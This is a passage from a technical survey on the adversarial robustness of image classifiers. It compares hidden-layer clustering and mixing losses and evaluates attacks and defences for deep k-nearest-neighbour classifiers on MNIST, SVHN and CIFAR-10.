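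Plain adversarial training, in the first row of the table, keeps 51.30% under PGD at a budget of about 8, compared with 44.08% for the ResNet of Bui and colleagues and 31.65% for the VGG16 baseline of ASK-Defense. The architecture, the training budget and the schedule make more difference than any of the hidden-layer losses. ASK-Defense reaches 40.36%, which is clearly better than its own baseline but still well below plain adversarial training on a ResNet-18.

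### Contrastive training on distilled data

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Margin and Boundary*, apply a similar loss to dataset distillation, which compresses a training set into a few synthetic images per class. Their method, C²R, adjusts the synthetic images so that a network trained on them resists attacks. Its contrastive loss pulls each image's representation towards those of its attacked version and other images of its class, and pushes it away from those of other classes.

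Like the ASK loss, it is the negative log of a share of total similarity, and the most similar images of other classes affect it most. The main difference is that ASK-Defense draws its references at random from each class, whereas Li and colleagues keep a queue of stored representations for every class and search it for the most similar examples of other classes. To reduce the computation needed for the search, they compare shortened representations but compute the loss on the full ones.

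With ten CIFAR-10 images per class and ε = 2, a network trained with neither of the method's two components averaged 24.81% accuracy over several attacks. Adding only the contrastive loss raised this to 26.04%. Adding only the other component, which trains on the most vulnerable images first, raised it to 26.73%, and adding both raised it to 28.41%. The contrastive loss therefore added 1.2 points on its own and 1.7 points when combined with the other component.

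C²R's advantage over other distillation methods depends heavily on the attack. D⁴M is a useful comparison because its clean accuracy is almost the same (48.16%, against 48.31% for C²R). It generates its images with a diffusion model and has no robustness loss.

| Attack and budget | D⁴M (%) | C²R (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 2 | 20.14 | 29.12 |
| AutoAttack, ε = 2 | 18.51 | 18.95 |
| PGD, ε = 4 | 5.86 | 6.84 |
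| AutoAttack, ε = 4 | 5.07 | 2.31 |

With ten images per class, C²R leads by nine points under PGD at ε = 2 but by less than half a point under AutoAttack, and at ε = 4 it falls behind under AutoAttack. Much of the gain under PGD therefore seems to come from that attack being poorly suited to the network. With one image per class, C²R still leads under AutoAttack at ε = 2, with 21.20% accuracy against 19.37% for ROME, the best earlier method, and 7.88% for D⁴M. At ε = 8, the budget used in most of the other experiments, PGD reduces C²R's accuracy to 4.17% with one image per class and 0.88% with ten.

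## Experiments that mix the classes instead

ASK-Defense and the prototype loss are both based on the assumption that a hidden layer should keep the classes apart. Frosst and colleagues instead rewarded networks for mixing classes in the hidden layers, and the networks became slightly more accurate. They also found more mixing in the early layers of an adversarially trained network than in those of an ordinary network. Other researchers report that adversarial training clusters images by class, but the two findings conflict less than they seem to because they come from different layers, datasets and measurements.

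### Rewarding a network for mixing

The objective adds a term for every hidden layer to the ordinary cross-entropy:

$$\min_\theta\; \Big[L_{\text{ce}} + \alpha \sum_{l} \min_T\, l_{sn}^{\,l}(T)\Big], \qquad \alpha < 0.$$

Here $l_{sn}^{\,l}(T)$ is the soft nearest neighbour loss at layer $l$, which is low when images lie closest to others of their own class. Because α is negative, raising that loss lowers the objective. Suppose α = −0.1 and, at some layer, the share of total closeness that comes from each image's own class falls from half to a tenth. That loss rises from 0.69 to 2.30, so the objective falls by 0.16 if the cross-entropy stays the same. Keeping the cross-entropy low still requires the last layer to separate the classes, so mixing helps only where later layers can undo it. Because the objective uses the lowest loss over all temperatures, a network has to mix the classes at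 every temperature to benefit.

If training gathers each class into its own cluster, an image that lands outside all the clusters may get an arbitrary label, so Frosst and colleagues wanted hidden layers to group images by features that cut across classes. Papernot and Frosst (2019) suggest in *How to know when machine learning does not know* that an attacked or unfamiliar image, which lacks these features, would then land far from the training data. A DkNN could detect such an image because it would have unusually few neighbours from the predicted class. Papernot and Frosst decided against adversarial training for this purpose because it makes the defender react to known attacks.

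Ordinary training already produces some mixing. Frosst and colleagues tracked the nearest-neighbour loss in the last block of a ResNet learning CIFAR-10. After an early drop, it rose in every layer except the block's output layer, where it kept falling. In a small network learning MNIST, the loss fell during training, probably because digits are easier to tell apart by their raw pixels.

The gains in accuracy were small. On CIFAR-10, the mixed networks averaged 89.90% over 100 training runs and the ordinary networks 89.71%, a difference of 19 images in a test set of 10,000. Over four runs each, the gain was 0.34 points on MNIST and 0.81 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The printed averages for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, are probably a copying error, because they are higher than the best single runs and match the CIFAR-10 averages to the second decimal. Frosst and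 colleagues left out dropout and other regularisers to isolate the effect of the loss. Mixing delayed overfitting on SVHN by about 5,000 steps, so part of its benefit might disappear in a network that already uses such regularisers.

They also used an automatic search to tune α, the learning rate and the starting temperature over 64 training runs on CIFAR-10. The search range included positive values of α, which separate the classes, but the search settled on large negative ones. This is decent evidence that mixing helps clean accuracy in that network, though the search didn't measure accuracy under attack.

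### Credibility on attacked images

Frosst and colleagues claim that mixing makes outliers easier to recognise, and state that they do not claim robustness to adversarial examples. They tested their claim with the credibility score of a DkNN. Ideally, average credibility would equal accuracy, so it would be 0.3 on a set of attacked images where the DkNN gets 30% right.

They attacked networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN with the fast gradient sign method and with an iterative attack, PGD without the random start. On SVHN the budgets ranged from about 3 to 128, and the iterative attack took 1,000 steps. They also transferred adversarial examples from other networks, some trained with the mixing loss and some without, to check for gradient masking. Under all these attacks, credibility tracked accuracy more closely in the networks trained with the mixing loss, though not perfectly.

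A good match between average credibility and accuracy is weak evidence of robustness. If an attack cuts accuracy to 5% and average credibility to 0.05, the match is perfect, but the classifier is still wrong on 95% of the images. The larger budgets also make detection easier than it would be in practice, because a budget of 128 lets an attacker turn any picture into uniform grey. More importantly, the attacks targeted the network's output and were not designed to change the neighbours' vote. Papernot and Frosst acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the DkNN would look for images with high credibility in a wrong class.

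How the classes mix also seems to matter. When Frosst and colleagues maximised the triplet loss on MNIST instead, credibility did not match accuracy any better. In their two-dimensional illustration, maximising the triplet loss packed the points densely around a circle, while maximising the soft nearest neighbour loss spread them across the space.

The mixing loss and the ASK loss therefore have different goals. Detection only requires an attacked truck image to have few automobiles among its neighbours, even if it also has few trucks, while ASK-Defense requires most of the neighbours to be trucks.

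### An adversarially trained network on digits

Frosst and colleagues tested whether networks that mix classes are easier to attack, as the smaller distances between classes might suggest. They trained two MNIST networks with the same architecture, one with Mądry and colleagues' procedure and the other on clean digits, and added no hidden-layer loss to either. At each layer, they then measured the soft nearest neighbour loss, which is higher when classes are more mixed.

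| Layer | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 1.39 | 2.21 | +0.82 |
| Second convolutional layer | 0.75 | 1.97 | +1.22 |
| Fully connected layer | 1.75 | 0.46 | −1.29 |
| Logits | 0.13 | 0.21 | +0.08 |

Frosst and colleagues emphasise the convolutional layers, where the adversarially trained network mixes the classes much more, and take this as support for their approach. But the difference is even larger in the fully connected layer, where the adversarially trained network separates the classes more. A defender who wanted to copy the robust network would mix the classes in the early layers and separate them in the later ones.

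The measurement is also fragile because it comes from a single batch of 128 test digits and uses a fixed temperature of 100, which makes it depend on the scale of the representations. Suppose a digit has 12 others of its class at a squared distance of 50 and 115 digits of other classes at 100. Its loss is 1.92. Dividing every representation by ten leaves the arrangement the same but raises the loss to 2.35, almost the 2.36 it would have if all the digits were equally far away. Multiplying the original representations by three instead lowers the loss to 0.10. The 2.21 in the first layer could therefore mean thorough mixing or just small activations. Choosing the best temperature for each layer, as Frosst and colleagues did in their training objective, would have removed this ambiguity.

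MNIST itself may explain part of the difference in the first layer. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their robust MNIST networks used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. In effect, the layer passed on three copies of the image, each thresholded at a different brightness. This works for digits because most pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so a threshold in between removes most of the perturbation. Such a layer does almost nothing to sort digits by class, and its 29 unused filters add nothing to the distances between images. If the network of Frosst and colleagues learned the same thresholding, both effects would push its loss towards 2.36.

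The trick doesn't seem to be general. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports such filters in an MNIST network trained against attacks that limit the change to each pixel, but not in networks trained against attacks with two other kinds of limit. The network with these filters resisted gradient attacks well but did poorly against attacks that use only the predicted labels, which is a symptom of gradient masking. *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022) compares 71 public robust models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with ordinary models of the same architectures. The robust models' filters were less sparse, the reverse of the MNIST pattern. They differed most from those of ordinary models in the first layer and the deepest ones, so adversarial training may well also change the arrangement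 of classes differently at different depths.

### Clustering by depth on photographs

The main evidence for clustering comes from Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks from Clustering Effect Perspective*. They computed the average representation of each class at every convolutional layer of adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks, then assigned CIFAR-10 test images to the nearest class average. The accuracy of this method rose with depth until it was about as high as the network's own accuracy, which was 81% late in training. The pattern was the same for TRADES and MART.

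This shows that robust networks cluster images by class in their late layers. It doesn't show that they cluster more than ordinary networks do, because the comparison covers only adversarially trained networks. The result is consistent with the MNIST measurements, where the robust network's late layers also separated the classes well.

Su and colleagues make the missing comparison between standard and adversarial training, using ResNet18 and VGG networks on CIFAR-10. They measured the spread within classes relative to the distance between them. This ratio fell from layer to layer under both kinds of training, but more slowly under adversarial training, which suggests that the middle layers of the robust networks were less clustered. Both kinds of network still ended in neural collapse on the training images. These findings agree with the MNIST results on depth and avoid the problem of a fixed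 temperature. They also make it less likely that the mixing in earlier layers is specific to digits.

Late clustering doesn't guarantee a correct label either. Jin and colleagues attacked their networks with PGD and with LAFEAT, an attack that uses the hidden layers as well as the output. LAFEAT lowered the accuracy of a MART-trained network to 40.35%, compared with 44.68% for PGD, but it moved the hidden representations less on average than PGD did and left more images nearest to their own class average. The output layer mislabelled many images that were still in the right cluster. A nearest-neighbour vote might have classified them correctly, although LAFEAT wasn't designed to fool one.

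Jin and colleagues then trained networks to cluster each class more tightly. Their method, sufficient adversarial training (SAT), penalises the spread of each class in the last block. SAT also changes the training attack so that it sometimes searches for perturbations that move the hidden layers less.

| Network and training | AutoAttack (%) | LAFEAT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, plain adversarial training | 38.02 | 37.05 |
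| ResNet-18, SAT | 42.52 | 43.08 |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 43.38 | 42.02 |
| ResNet-18, SAT with TRADES | 43.69 | 45.35 |
| WideResNet, plain adversarial training | 44.24 | 41.71 |
| WideResNet, SAT | 44.10 | 43.75 |

SAT helps consistently against LAFEAT, but its benefit under AutoAttack nearly vanishes with TRADES and disappears on the larger network. The experiment doesn't show that clustering caused the gains, because the training attack changed too. Jin and colleagues also trained without data augmentation, which makes overfitting worse and may be why their plain ResNet-18 scores almost ten points lower under AutoAttack than the one Singh and colleagues trained.

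### Separate clusters can share features

Even in the last layers of robust networks, some classes lie closer together than others. Bai, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models*, measured the distances between class averages in ResNet-18. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the vehicle classes lay close together, as did the animal classes, and the two groups were far apart. The pattern was weaker after ordinary training. Attacks mostly made the robust network mistake one animal for another, and almost never made it confuse an animal with a vehicle. Adding a penalty that strengthens the grouping raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.58% to 47.21% at the best point in training, and from 41.90% to 43.21% at the end.

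Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, offer an explanation. Wheels help a network tell trucks from frogs, but they also raise the automobile score. Training labels that count "truck" as entirely right and every other class as entirely wrong penalise that higher score, so a network that trains for too long stops relying on wheels and relies on features that only trucks have. Wei and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified linear model with three classes. In that model, adversarial training above a certain perturbation budget drops the shared features completely, even though keeping them would make correct classification under attack more likely.

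To test the idea on real networks, they recorded how much each feature in the last hidden layer contributed to the correct class's score on attacked images. They then added up the similarities between the classes' average contributions. With ten classes, the sum could reach 90.

| Stage of training, ε = 8 | Similarity between classes | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 | 16.7 | 36.9 |
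| Most robust point | 25.6 | 47.8 |
| End of training | 9.0 | 42.5 |

Similarity peaks along with robustness and then falls. But by the end of training, the network shares far fewer features than at epoch 10 yet is more robust, so robustness can't depend mainly on sharing. Wei and colleagues also report much lower similarity in ordinary networks. That comparison is weaker because they used clean images for the ordinary networks and attacked images for the robust ones, and attacks that push trucks towards automobiles could raise the similarity on their own.

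Classes can share features without being mixed in the sense of Frosst and colleagues. Suppose trucks score 1 for wheels and 1 for a cargo bed, while automobiles score 1 for wheels and 1 for a low roof. The two classes have a cosine similarity of 0.5. If each class is tightly clustered, though, every truck's nearest neighbours are trucks, and the soft nearest neighbour loss at a low temperature is close to zero. Robust networks can therefore cluster by class and share features between classes in the same layer.

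This matters for the ASK loss because it pushes an attacked truck hardest away from the most similar wrong class, usually automobiles, even when the similarity comes from shared features such as wheels. If Wei and colleagues are right, training with this loss for too long could erode useful shared features at the fourth block, much as training with ordinary labels does at the output. They found that adversarial training kept more shared features and overfitted less when a second network supplied softer labels, which assigned some probability to related classes. A defender could modify the ASK loss similarly by giving automobiles a small share of the target similarity for a truck.

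## Attacks aimed at the nearest-neighbour vote

When a nearest-neighbour vote decides the label, an attacker who knows this will try to change the neighbours and can ignore the softmax output. The vote has no usable gradient, so the attacker has to use the gradient of a smooth substitute. Researchers have tried several substitutes since 2018, and some work much better than others. On one network, a better substitute cut the measured accuracy by more than 20 points.

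### Why the vote gives no gradient

A stored example gets a vote if its distance $d_i$ from the input is no more than η, the distance to the k-th nearest example. The number of votes for "automobile" is then

$$V_{\text{auto}} = \sum_{i:\,y_i = \text{auto}} \mathbf{1}[d_i \leq \eta].$$

Each term is a step function, flat on both sides of the threshold, so the vote gives PGD no gradient to follow. If the threshold is 1.0, reducing the attacked truck's distance from an automobile from 1.5 to 1.2 leaves the count unchanged. Trying every possible set of neighbours is also infeasible, since even 2,000 stored examples contain about 265 trillion sets of five.

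### Matching a single guide image

Papernot and McDaniel tried an attack of their own when they proposed the DkNN. It avoids the vote altogether. The attacker picks a *guide*, an image $x_g$ of another class whose first-layer representation is as close as possible to that of the image under attack, and then looks for the perturbation that brings the two representations closest together:

$$\min_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \|f_1(x+\delta) - f_1(x_g)\|.$$

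Every later layer computes its output from the first layer's, so if the attacked truck matched the guide exactly at the first layer, it would have the same neighbours as the guide at every layer.

The attack succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST digits with a budget of about 77 (0.3 for pixels between 0 and 1), and on 70.0% of SVHN house numbers with a budget of about 26. Papernot and McDaniel observed that many of the successful images looked ambiguous to a person or clearly showed the wrong digit. They described the DkNN as robust to the adaptive attacks they had considered.

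Another result in the same paper casts doubt on this. An iterative attack on the network's ordinary output, with a smaller MNIST budget of about 64, left the DkNN only 16.8% accurate, so it fooled the vote on more than 80% of digits. The attack aimed at the vote had a larger budget but fooled it on fewer than 20%. An attacker who knows about the vote can still use an attack that ignores it, so the attack aimed at the vote was probably a poor one.

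Matching seems to be too strict a goal. The attacker usually can't match the guide exactly within the budget, and a near match at the first layer may not produce the guide's neighbours at later layers. The attacker also doesn't need to imitate any particular automobile, only to get more automobiles than trucks among the neighbours.

### A soft threshold

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, kept the counting and softened the step. They replaced it with a sigmoid, $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-\alpha u})$, which rises smoothly from zero to one, and set the steepness α to 4. The attack on a DkNN goes as follows:

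1. Find the wrong class whose average is closest to the image, and take the $m$ training examples of that class that are closest to the image at the first layer. For the DkNN, $m = k = 75$.
2. For each layer λ, fix a threshold $\eta_\lambda$ equal to the average distance from a training example to its k-th nearest neighbour.
3. Adjust the perturbation for 400 rounds to minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{\lambda} \sigma\big(\|f_\lambda(x_i) - f_\lambda(x+\delta)\| - \eta_\lambda\big).$$

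The sum falls as more of the chosen examples come within the threshold at more of the layers. The sigmoid also concentrates the attack on examples that are close to getting a vote. If the threshold is 0.5, an automobile at a distance of 0.6 pulls on the image with a strength of 0.96, and one at 1.5 with a strength of only 0.07. The drawback is that an image that starts far from all the chosen examples has almost no gradient.

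Sitawarin and Wagner reimplemented the DkNN for MNIST and ran both attacks on it. Some of their tests limit the change to each pixel, while others limit the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. Pixel values range from 0 to 1.

| Attack on the DkNN | Limit | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.83 |
| Single guide | 51 per pixel | 88.91 |
| Soft threshold | 51 per pixel | 17.44 |
| Single guide | Length of about 3.4 | 50.04 |
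| Soft threshold | Length of about 3.4 | 0.59 |

When each pixel could change by up to 77, the soft-threshold attack caused every digit to be misclassified. Papernot and McDaniel's attack had succeeded on a fifth of the digits at the same limit.

One attacked digit from Sitawarin and Wagner, a six that the DkNN labels a five, helps explain this. Its neighbours are still mostly sixes at the first layer but mostly fives at the later layers. Papernot and McDaniel had argued that an attacker would have to win at every layer, including the first. But the DkNN pools votes across layers, so with four layers of 75 neighbours each, three layers can outvote the other. The divided vote does lower the prediction's credibility, but this matters only if the defender checks it.

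The soft threshold did much worse against a kNN vote on raw pixels, where the same budget of 51 reduced accuracy only from 95.74% to 85.14%. The ASK-Attack later reduced a similar classifier's accuracy to 70.5% with a budget of 60, so part of the difference came from the attack. Still, the vote on hidden representations was far easier to change than the vote on pixels, which is expected if the network magnifies small changes.

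### What a clustering loss does to the vote

A few months later, the same researchers proposed a defence in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019). They used a kNN vote at one hidden layer and compared many ways of training the underlying network, one of which added the soft nearest neighbour loss. They tried both signs of this loss term and reported the better setting, which separated the classes. Training used only clean digits, so the result is direct evidence on whether class clustering helps by itself.

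They measured robustness as the average length of the shortest perturbation their attack could find, so higher is better. They also estimated the network's sensitivity, which is the largest factor by which a tiny change to the input can grow by the time it reaches the layer where the vote takes place.

| Representation used for the vote | Clean accuracy (%) | Perturbation needed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
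| Raw pixels | 94.57 | 3.14 | 1 |
| Ordinary training | 98.70 | 2.11 | 26.2 |
| With soft nearest neighbour loss | 99.40 | 1.71 | 37.8 |
| Autoencoder (trained to reconstruct digits, without labels) | 95.09 | 3.07 | 1.5 |

Of the seven networks that Sitawarin and Wagner trained without attacked images, the one trained with the clustering loss had the highest clean accuracy and the lowest robustness. Its softmax output was also easier to attack than the ordinary network's (1.25 against 1.47). They suggest that the loss made the network more sensitive, and their measurements support this. This is the theoretical failure case in which training moves the classes apart but also makes the network steeper, and the steepness has the larger effect. The result covers one small network on digits, and ASK-Defense differs by training on attacked images.

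The paper also contains a clear case of gradient masking. One network that Sitawarin and Wagner trained on attacks with a per-pixel limit at first seemed very robust, because the gradient attack could hardly find adversarial examples for it. They were suspicious and ran a boundary attack, which needs only the predicted labels. It starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original while staying on the wrong side of the decision boundary. On the first hundred digits it found perturbations averaging about 2.0 in length, shorter than the 2.11 for ordinary training. Smoothing the vote had not been enough to prevent masking, since the network below it could still have misleading gradients.

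### Shorter perturbations and a changed ranking

In *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (2020), Sitawarin and Wagner improved their attack. The new objective is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\big\{w_i\big(\|x_i - (x+\delta)\|^2 - \eta^2\big) + \Delta,\; 0\big\} + c\,\|\delta\|^2,$$

where Δ is a tiny constant that prevents ties and $c$ sets the penalty on longer perturbations. Against a DkNN, the distances are those between hidden representations, and the attack adds up the terms for all the layers. The weight $w_i$ is 1 for an automobile and −1 for a truck. An automobile outside the threshold now pulls on the image however far away it is, and stops pulling once it is inside.

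Other changes also mattered. The old attack chose its examples and threshold only once, at the start, although both become outdated as the attack alters the image. The new one recomputes them at regular intervals. Half of the examples now come from the image's own class, so the attack pushes trucks out of the neighbourhood as well as pulling automobiles in. It also runs several times, sometimes starting from nearby training images of other classes, in case a run from the original image gets stuck.

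Sitawarin and Wagner checked both attacks against an exact method published by Yang and colleagues, which works when the vote uses only the single nearest neighbour on raw pixels. The method treats the region around each stored example as a cell with flat sides and computes the shortest distance into a cell of another class. On threes and fives from MNIST, the true average distance was 2.48. The 2019 attack overestimated it by 39%, at 3.43, and the 2020 attack by 11%, at 2.75. The exact method took about 30 hours and the 2020 attack about five minutes. The exact method is infeasible with five neighbours, and it cannot be used at all on a hidden layer because the cells no longer have flat sides in pixel space.

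They then ran both attacks on several defences, using the same trained models each time. The "normal" and "adversarial" versions differ in how the network was trained. Dubey and colleagues' defence combines features from several layers before searching for neighbours. The average lengths below are for 100 digits that each model had classified correctly.

| Model | 2019 attack | 2020 attack |
|---|---|---|
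| kNN on pixels | 3.32 | 2.19 |
| DkNN, normal | 1.99 | 1.75 |
| DkNN, adversarial | 2.68 | 2.46 |
| kNN at one layer, normal | 2.10 | 1.52 |
| kNN at one layer, adversarial | 2.93 | 2.30 |
| Dubey and colleagues, normal | 2.01 | 1.26 |
| Dubey and colleagues, adversarial | 2.70 | 2.40 |

For comparison, a standard attack on the softmax output needed an average of 1.40 against the normal network and 2.83 against the adversarially trained one.

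Sitawarin and Wagner developed the single-layer defence themselves. Under their 2019 attack, its adversarial version looked slightly better than plain adversarial training, at 2.93 against 2.83. Under the 2020 attack, the same defence was clearly worse than plain adversarial training, at 2.30.

The new ranking could also change, because these lengths are upper bounds on the shortest perturbation, and a better attack on the softmax output might lower its 2.83 too. The table removes the evidence that a nearest-neighbour vote adds robustness to an adversarially trained network, though the normal DkNN kept a modest advantage over the normal network, 1.75 against 1.40.

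### A network that imitates the vote

Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *AdvKnn*, instead trained a single fully connected layer on top of one hidden layer to predict the outcome of the vote. The added layer has ordinary gradients, so an attacker can run any standard attack through it and see whether the resulting image also fools the real vote.

They trained it mainly to predict the share of neighbours in each class, with less weight on the winning label. An image is labelled a truck whether all 75 of its neighbours are trucks or only 40 are, but in the second case the label is much closer to changing, and the attacker can see this from the shares. Imitating the shares as well as the label made the attack stronger on every dataset. On SVHN, it reduced the DkNN's accuracy to 10.23%, compared with 13.98% for imitating the label alone.

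On MNIST, an iterative attack through the imitation network reduced the DkNN's accuracy to 5.97%, compared with 16.80% for the same attack on the ordinary output. These two figures may come from different models, however, because the DkNN baselines for MNIST and SVHN under both kinds of attack are identical to those Papernot and McDaniel had published. Li, Chen and colleagues may have copied the baselines instead of measuring them on their own network.

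They also present their attack as stronger than Sitawarin and Wagner's, which left accuracy at 17.44%. But they say they took their attack settings from Papernot and McDaniel, which means they used a budget of 64, while Sitawarin and Wagner used 51. A larger budget would lower accuracy even if the attacks were equally strong.

Attacking through a network trained to imitate the vote can work poorly, because the network can predict the vote correctly on most images and still have gradients that point the wrong way. On Fashion-MNIST, the iterative attack reduced a single-layer kNN to 5.82% accuracy when it targeted the ordinary output and to 7.54% when it went through the imitation network, so imitation made the attack slightly weaker.

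### What a credibility threshold catches, and what it costs

Even if an attack changes the result of the vote, a defender can reject the prediction when its credibility is too low. Sitawarin and Wagner tested a credibility threshold of 0.1 against their soft-threshold attack on MNIST. It rejected 72% of the adversarial examples made with a budget of 51 and 57% of those made with a budget of 77, but it also lowered accuracy on clean digits from 98.83% to 91.15%, which is very low for MNIST.

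With the smaller budget, the attack fooled the vote on about 83% of digits. If 28% of those pass the check, the system accepts a wrong label for about 23% of attacked digits. That is an improvement over 83%, but Sitawarin and Wagner designed the attack to fool the vote and did not try to raise credibility.

The loss of clean accuracy follows from the definition of credibility, which compares an image's neighbours with those of the calibration images. A clean image resembles the calibration images, so the chance that its true label scores below 0.1 is roughly one in ten or less. The threshold therefore roughly determines how many clean images are rejected. Li, Chen and colleagues tried a threshold of 0.5, which rejected 47.54% of clean digits and 71.42% of their adversarial examples. Their examples had an average credibility of 0.46, compared with 0.10 for Sitawarin and Wagner's at a budget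 of 51.

The 2020 attack provides the strongest evidence for using credibility as a filter. Sitawarin and Wagner changed its stopping rule so that it kept an image only if nearly all the neighbours came from the wrong class. Requiring at least 98% of them to do so, which gave a credibility of 0.275 or more, raised the average perturbation from 1.75 to 3.39. Requiring all of them to do so raised it to 4.03. Changes of this size are easy to see and often turn the digit into one of the other class. Sitawarin and Wagner concluded that credibility might work well as a filter on MNIST when the length of the perturbation is limited. They added that a better attack could prove them wrong, and changing the stopping rule is a weaker way to raise credibility than building it into the attack's objective.

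### ASK-Attack

Wang and colleagues tested these attacks on CIFAR-10 against an adversarially trained network. Their ASK-Attack maximises the ASK loss, which reduces how much of an image's total similarity to its nearest references comes from its own class. They compared it with AdvKnn and the 2019 soft-threshold attack on the same VGG16 network, using a budget of 4 for training and 8 for the attacks. The DkNN used five neighbours per layer and cosine similarity. The table shows the accuracy under each attack.

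| Layers that vote | Soft threshold (%) | AdvKnn (%) | ASK-Attack, random references (%) | ASK-Attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third block | 60.7 | 58.9 | 46.4 | 35.1 |
| Fourth block | 50.8 | 50.5 | 39.2 | 36.7 |
| Both | 54.85 | 54.1 | 49.4 | 41.0 |

Every column uses the same network, images and budget. A researcher with only the two older attacks would have concluded that the third block resists attack on about 60% of images and is the safer place for a vote. Under the ASK-Attack, that figure falls to 35.1%, slightly below the fourth block. On Imagenette, with a ResNet18, the third block resisted the ASK-Attack on 34.4% of images, compared with 58.8% for AdvKnn and 51.4% for the soft threshold.

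The gap probably overstates how much better the ASK-Attack is. Wang and colleagues gave every attack 20 steps, but Sitawarin and Wagner had used 400 for theirs. Twenty steps are nearly enough for the ASK-Attack, since raising the number to 100 against the fourth block lowered accuracy only from 36.7% to 35.96%. Wang and colleagues don't report the same check for the other two attacks. They did tune the steepness of the sigmoid in the soft-threshold attack, which favours that attack. They left out Sitawarin and Wagner's 2020 attack, although it had beaten the 2019 version on every model in the earlier comparison.

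The 35.1% remains an upper bound on the third block's robust accuracy, regardless of how well the other attacks ran.

A likely reason the ASK-Attack works better is that it uses references from the image's own class and pushes the image away from them. Sitawarin and Wagner added the same idea to their attack in 2020. Searching for nearby references also helps, especially at the third block, as the column for random references shows. A less likely explanation is that the ASK-Attack considers all nine wrong classes, while the soft-threshold attack picks one at the start. Wang and colleagues' targeted version also picks one class, by average distance, and with straight-line distance in place of the cosine it left 35.9% at the fourth block, compared with 34.46% for the untargeted version.

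Wang and colleagues also checked whether the 50 nearest neighbours of each clean image all had the same label. They did for 86.89% of the images that withstood the ASK-Attack, but for only 22.91% of those that did not. So images deep inside their own class are harder to attack, which is the idea behind ASK-Defense. But these may be the easiest images, which would resist attack under any kind of training, so the figures don't show that pulling other images deeper into their class would protect them.

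### When the attacker does not know the layers or k

To test whether a defender gains anything by keeping the vote's settings secret, Wang and colleagues attacked one set of layers while the DkNN voted at another.

| Layers that vote | Attack on third block (%) | Attack on fourth block (%) | Attack on both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third block | 35.1 | 49.0 | 38.6 |
| Fourth block | 55.2 | 36.7 | 37.1 |
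| Both | 48.2 | 41.9 | 41.0 |

An attacker who guesses the wrong block loses 14 to 18 points, but attacking both blocks limits the loss to 3.5 points, whichever one the defender uses. Attackers therefore have little reason to guess, and keeping the layers secret adds almost nothing to the defence.

The 55.2% also helps explain why Papernot and McDaniel's attack did so badly. The fourth block's only input is the third block's output, yet changing the neighbours at the third block often left those at the fourth unchanged. Their attack tries to get close to a guide at the first layer, which is an even less direct way to affect later layers.

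Adding more layers to the vote didn't help the defender either. When all five blocks voted and the attack targeted all five, accuracy was 40.1%, compared with 41.0% with two. Papernot and McDaniel had expected the early layers to be a serious obstacle. In this network the first two blocks are poor at telling the classes apart, so their votes may have little effect on accuracy.

Hiding the value of k has a somewhat larger effect. In these tests both blocks voted, and the attacker chose how many references per class to use.

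| References per class in the attack | DkNN with k = 15 (%) | DkNN with k = 75 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 40.72 | 46.80 |
| 75 | 41.57 | 40.80 |

An attacker does better to guess high, since guessing too high loses less than one point and guessing too low loses six. The larger loss is presumably because getting close to 15 automobiles isn't always enough to win a vote among 75 neighbours.

### Attacks on the output and on the vote

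In tests by Wang, Chen and Hero, the DkNN on an adversarially trained VGG16 beat the same network's softmax output by 15 points when PGD attacked the softmax. That result doesn't show how the vote would fare when attacked directly. The ASK-Attack results seem to answer this, since they come from the same laboratory and apparently the same network.

| Paper | Softmax under PGD (%) | DkNN under PGD on the softmax (%) | DkNN under ASK-Attack (%) |
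|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Chen and Hero | 31.62 | 46.66 | – |
| *ASK* | 31.65 | – | 41.0 |
| *RAILS* | 32.57 | 41.69 | 37.8 |

The first two papers use the same attack budget, architecture, training budget and voting blocks, and report almost identical softmax accuracies. Together, they suggest that attacking the vote lowers the DkNN's accuracy by about six points, or about seven with straight-line distance, for which *ASK* reports 39.26%. That would remove roughly half of the 15-point lead. But PGD took ten steps in one paper and the ASK-Attack took 20 in the other, and the DkNNs may also have searched for neighbours differently.

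A third paper from the laboratory shows that such differences can matter. *RAILS* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) also ran a DkNN on an adversarially trained VGG16 and attacked the softmax output with PGD at a budget of 8. Its DkNN kept 41.69% accuracy under attack, five points less than the DkNN in the first paper, although the two softmax accuracies were within a point of each other. Its clean accuracy was 86.63%, compared with 79.9% in the first paper. The two DkNNs must have differed in some way, and the effect was nearly as large as the six points attributed to the attack in the first comparison.

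The figures within *RAILS* are safer to compare because they share a model. The ASK-Attack lowered the DkNN from 41.69% to 37.8%. This 3.9-point drop may understate the danger, since the researchers had customised the attack for their own proposed classifier rather than for the DkNN.

AutoAttack was more effective than PGD against the softmax output, leaving 30.26% accuracy instead of 32.57%, but it did no better than PGD against the DkNN, leaving 41.77%. Aiming the attack at the vote instead of the output did help, so a high score under AutoAttack is weak evidence of robustness when a vote decides the label.

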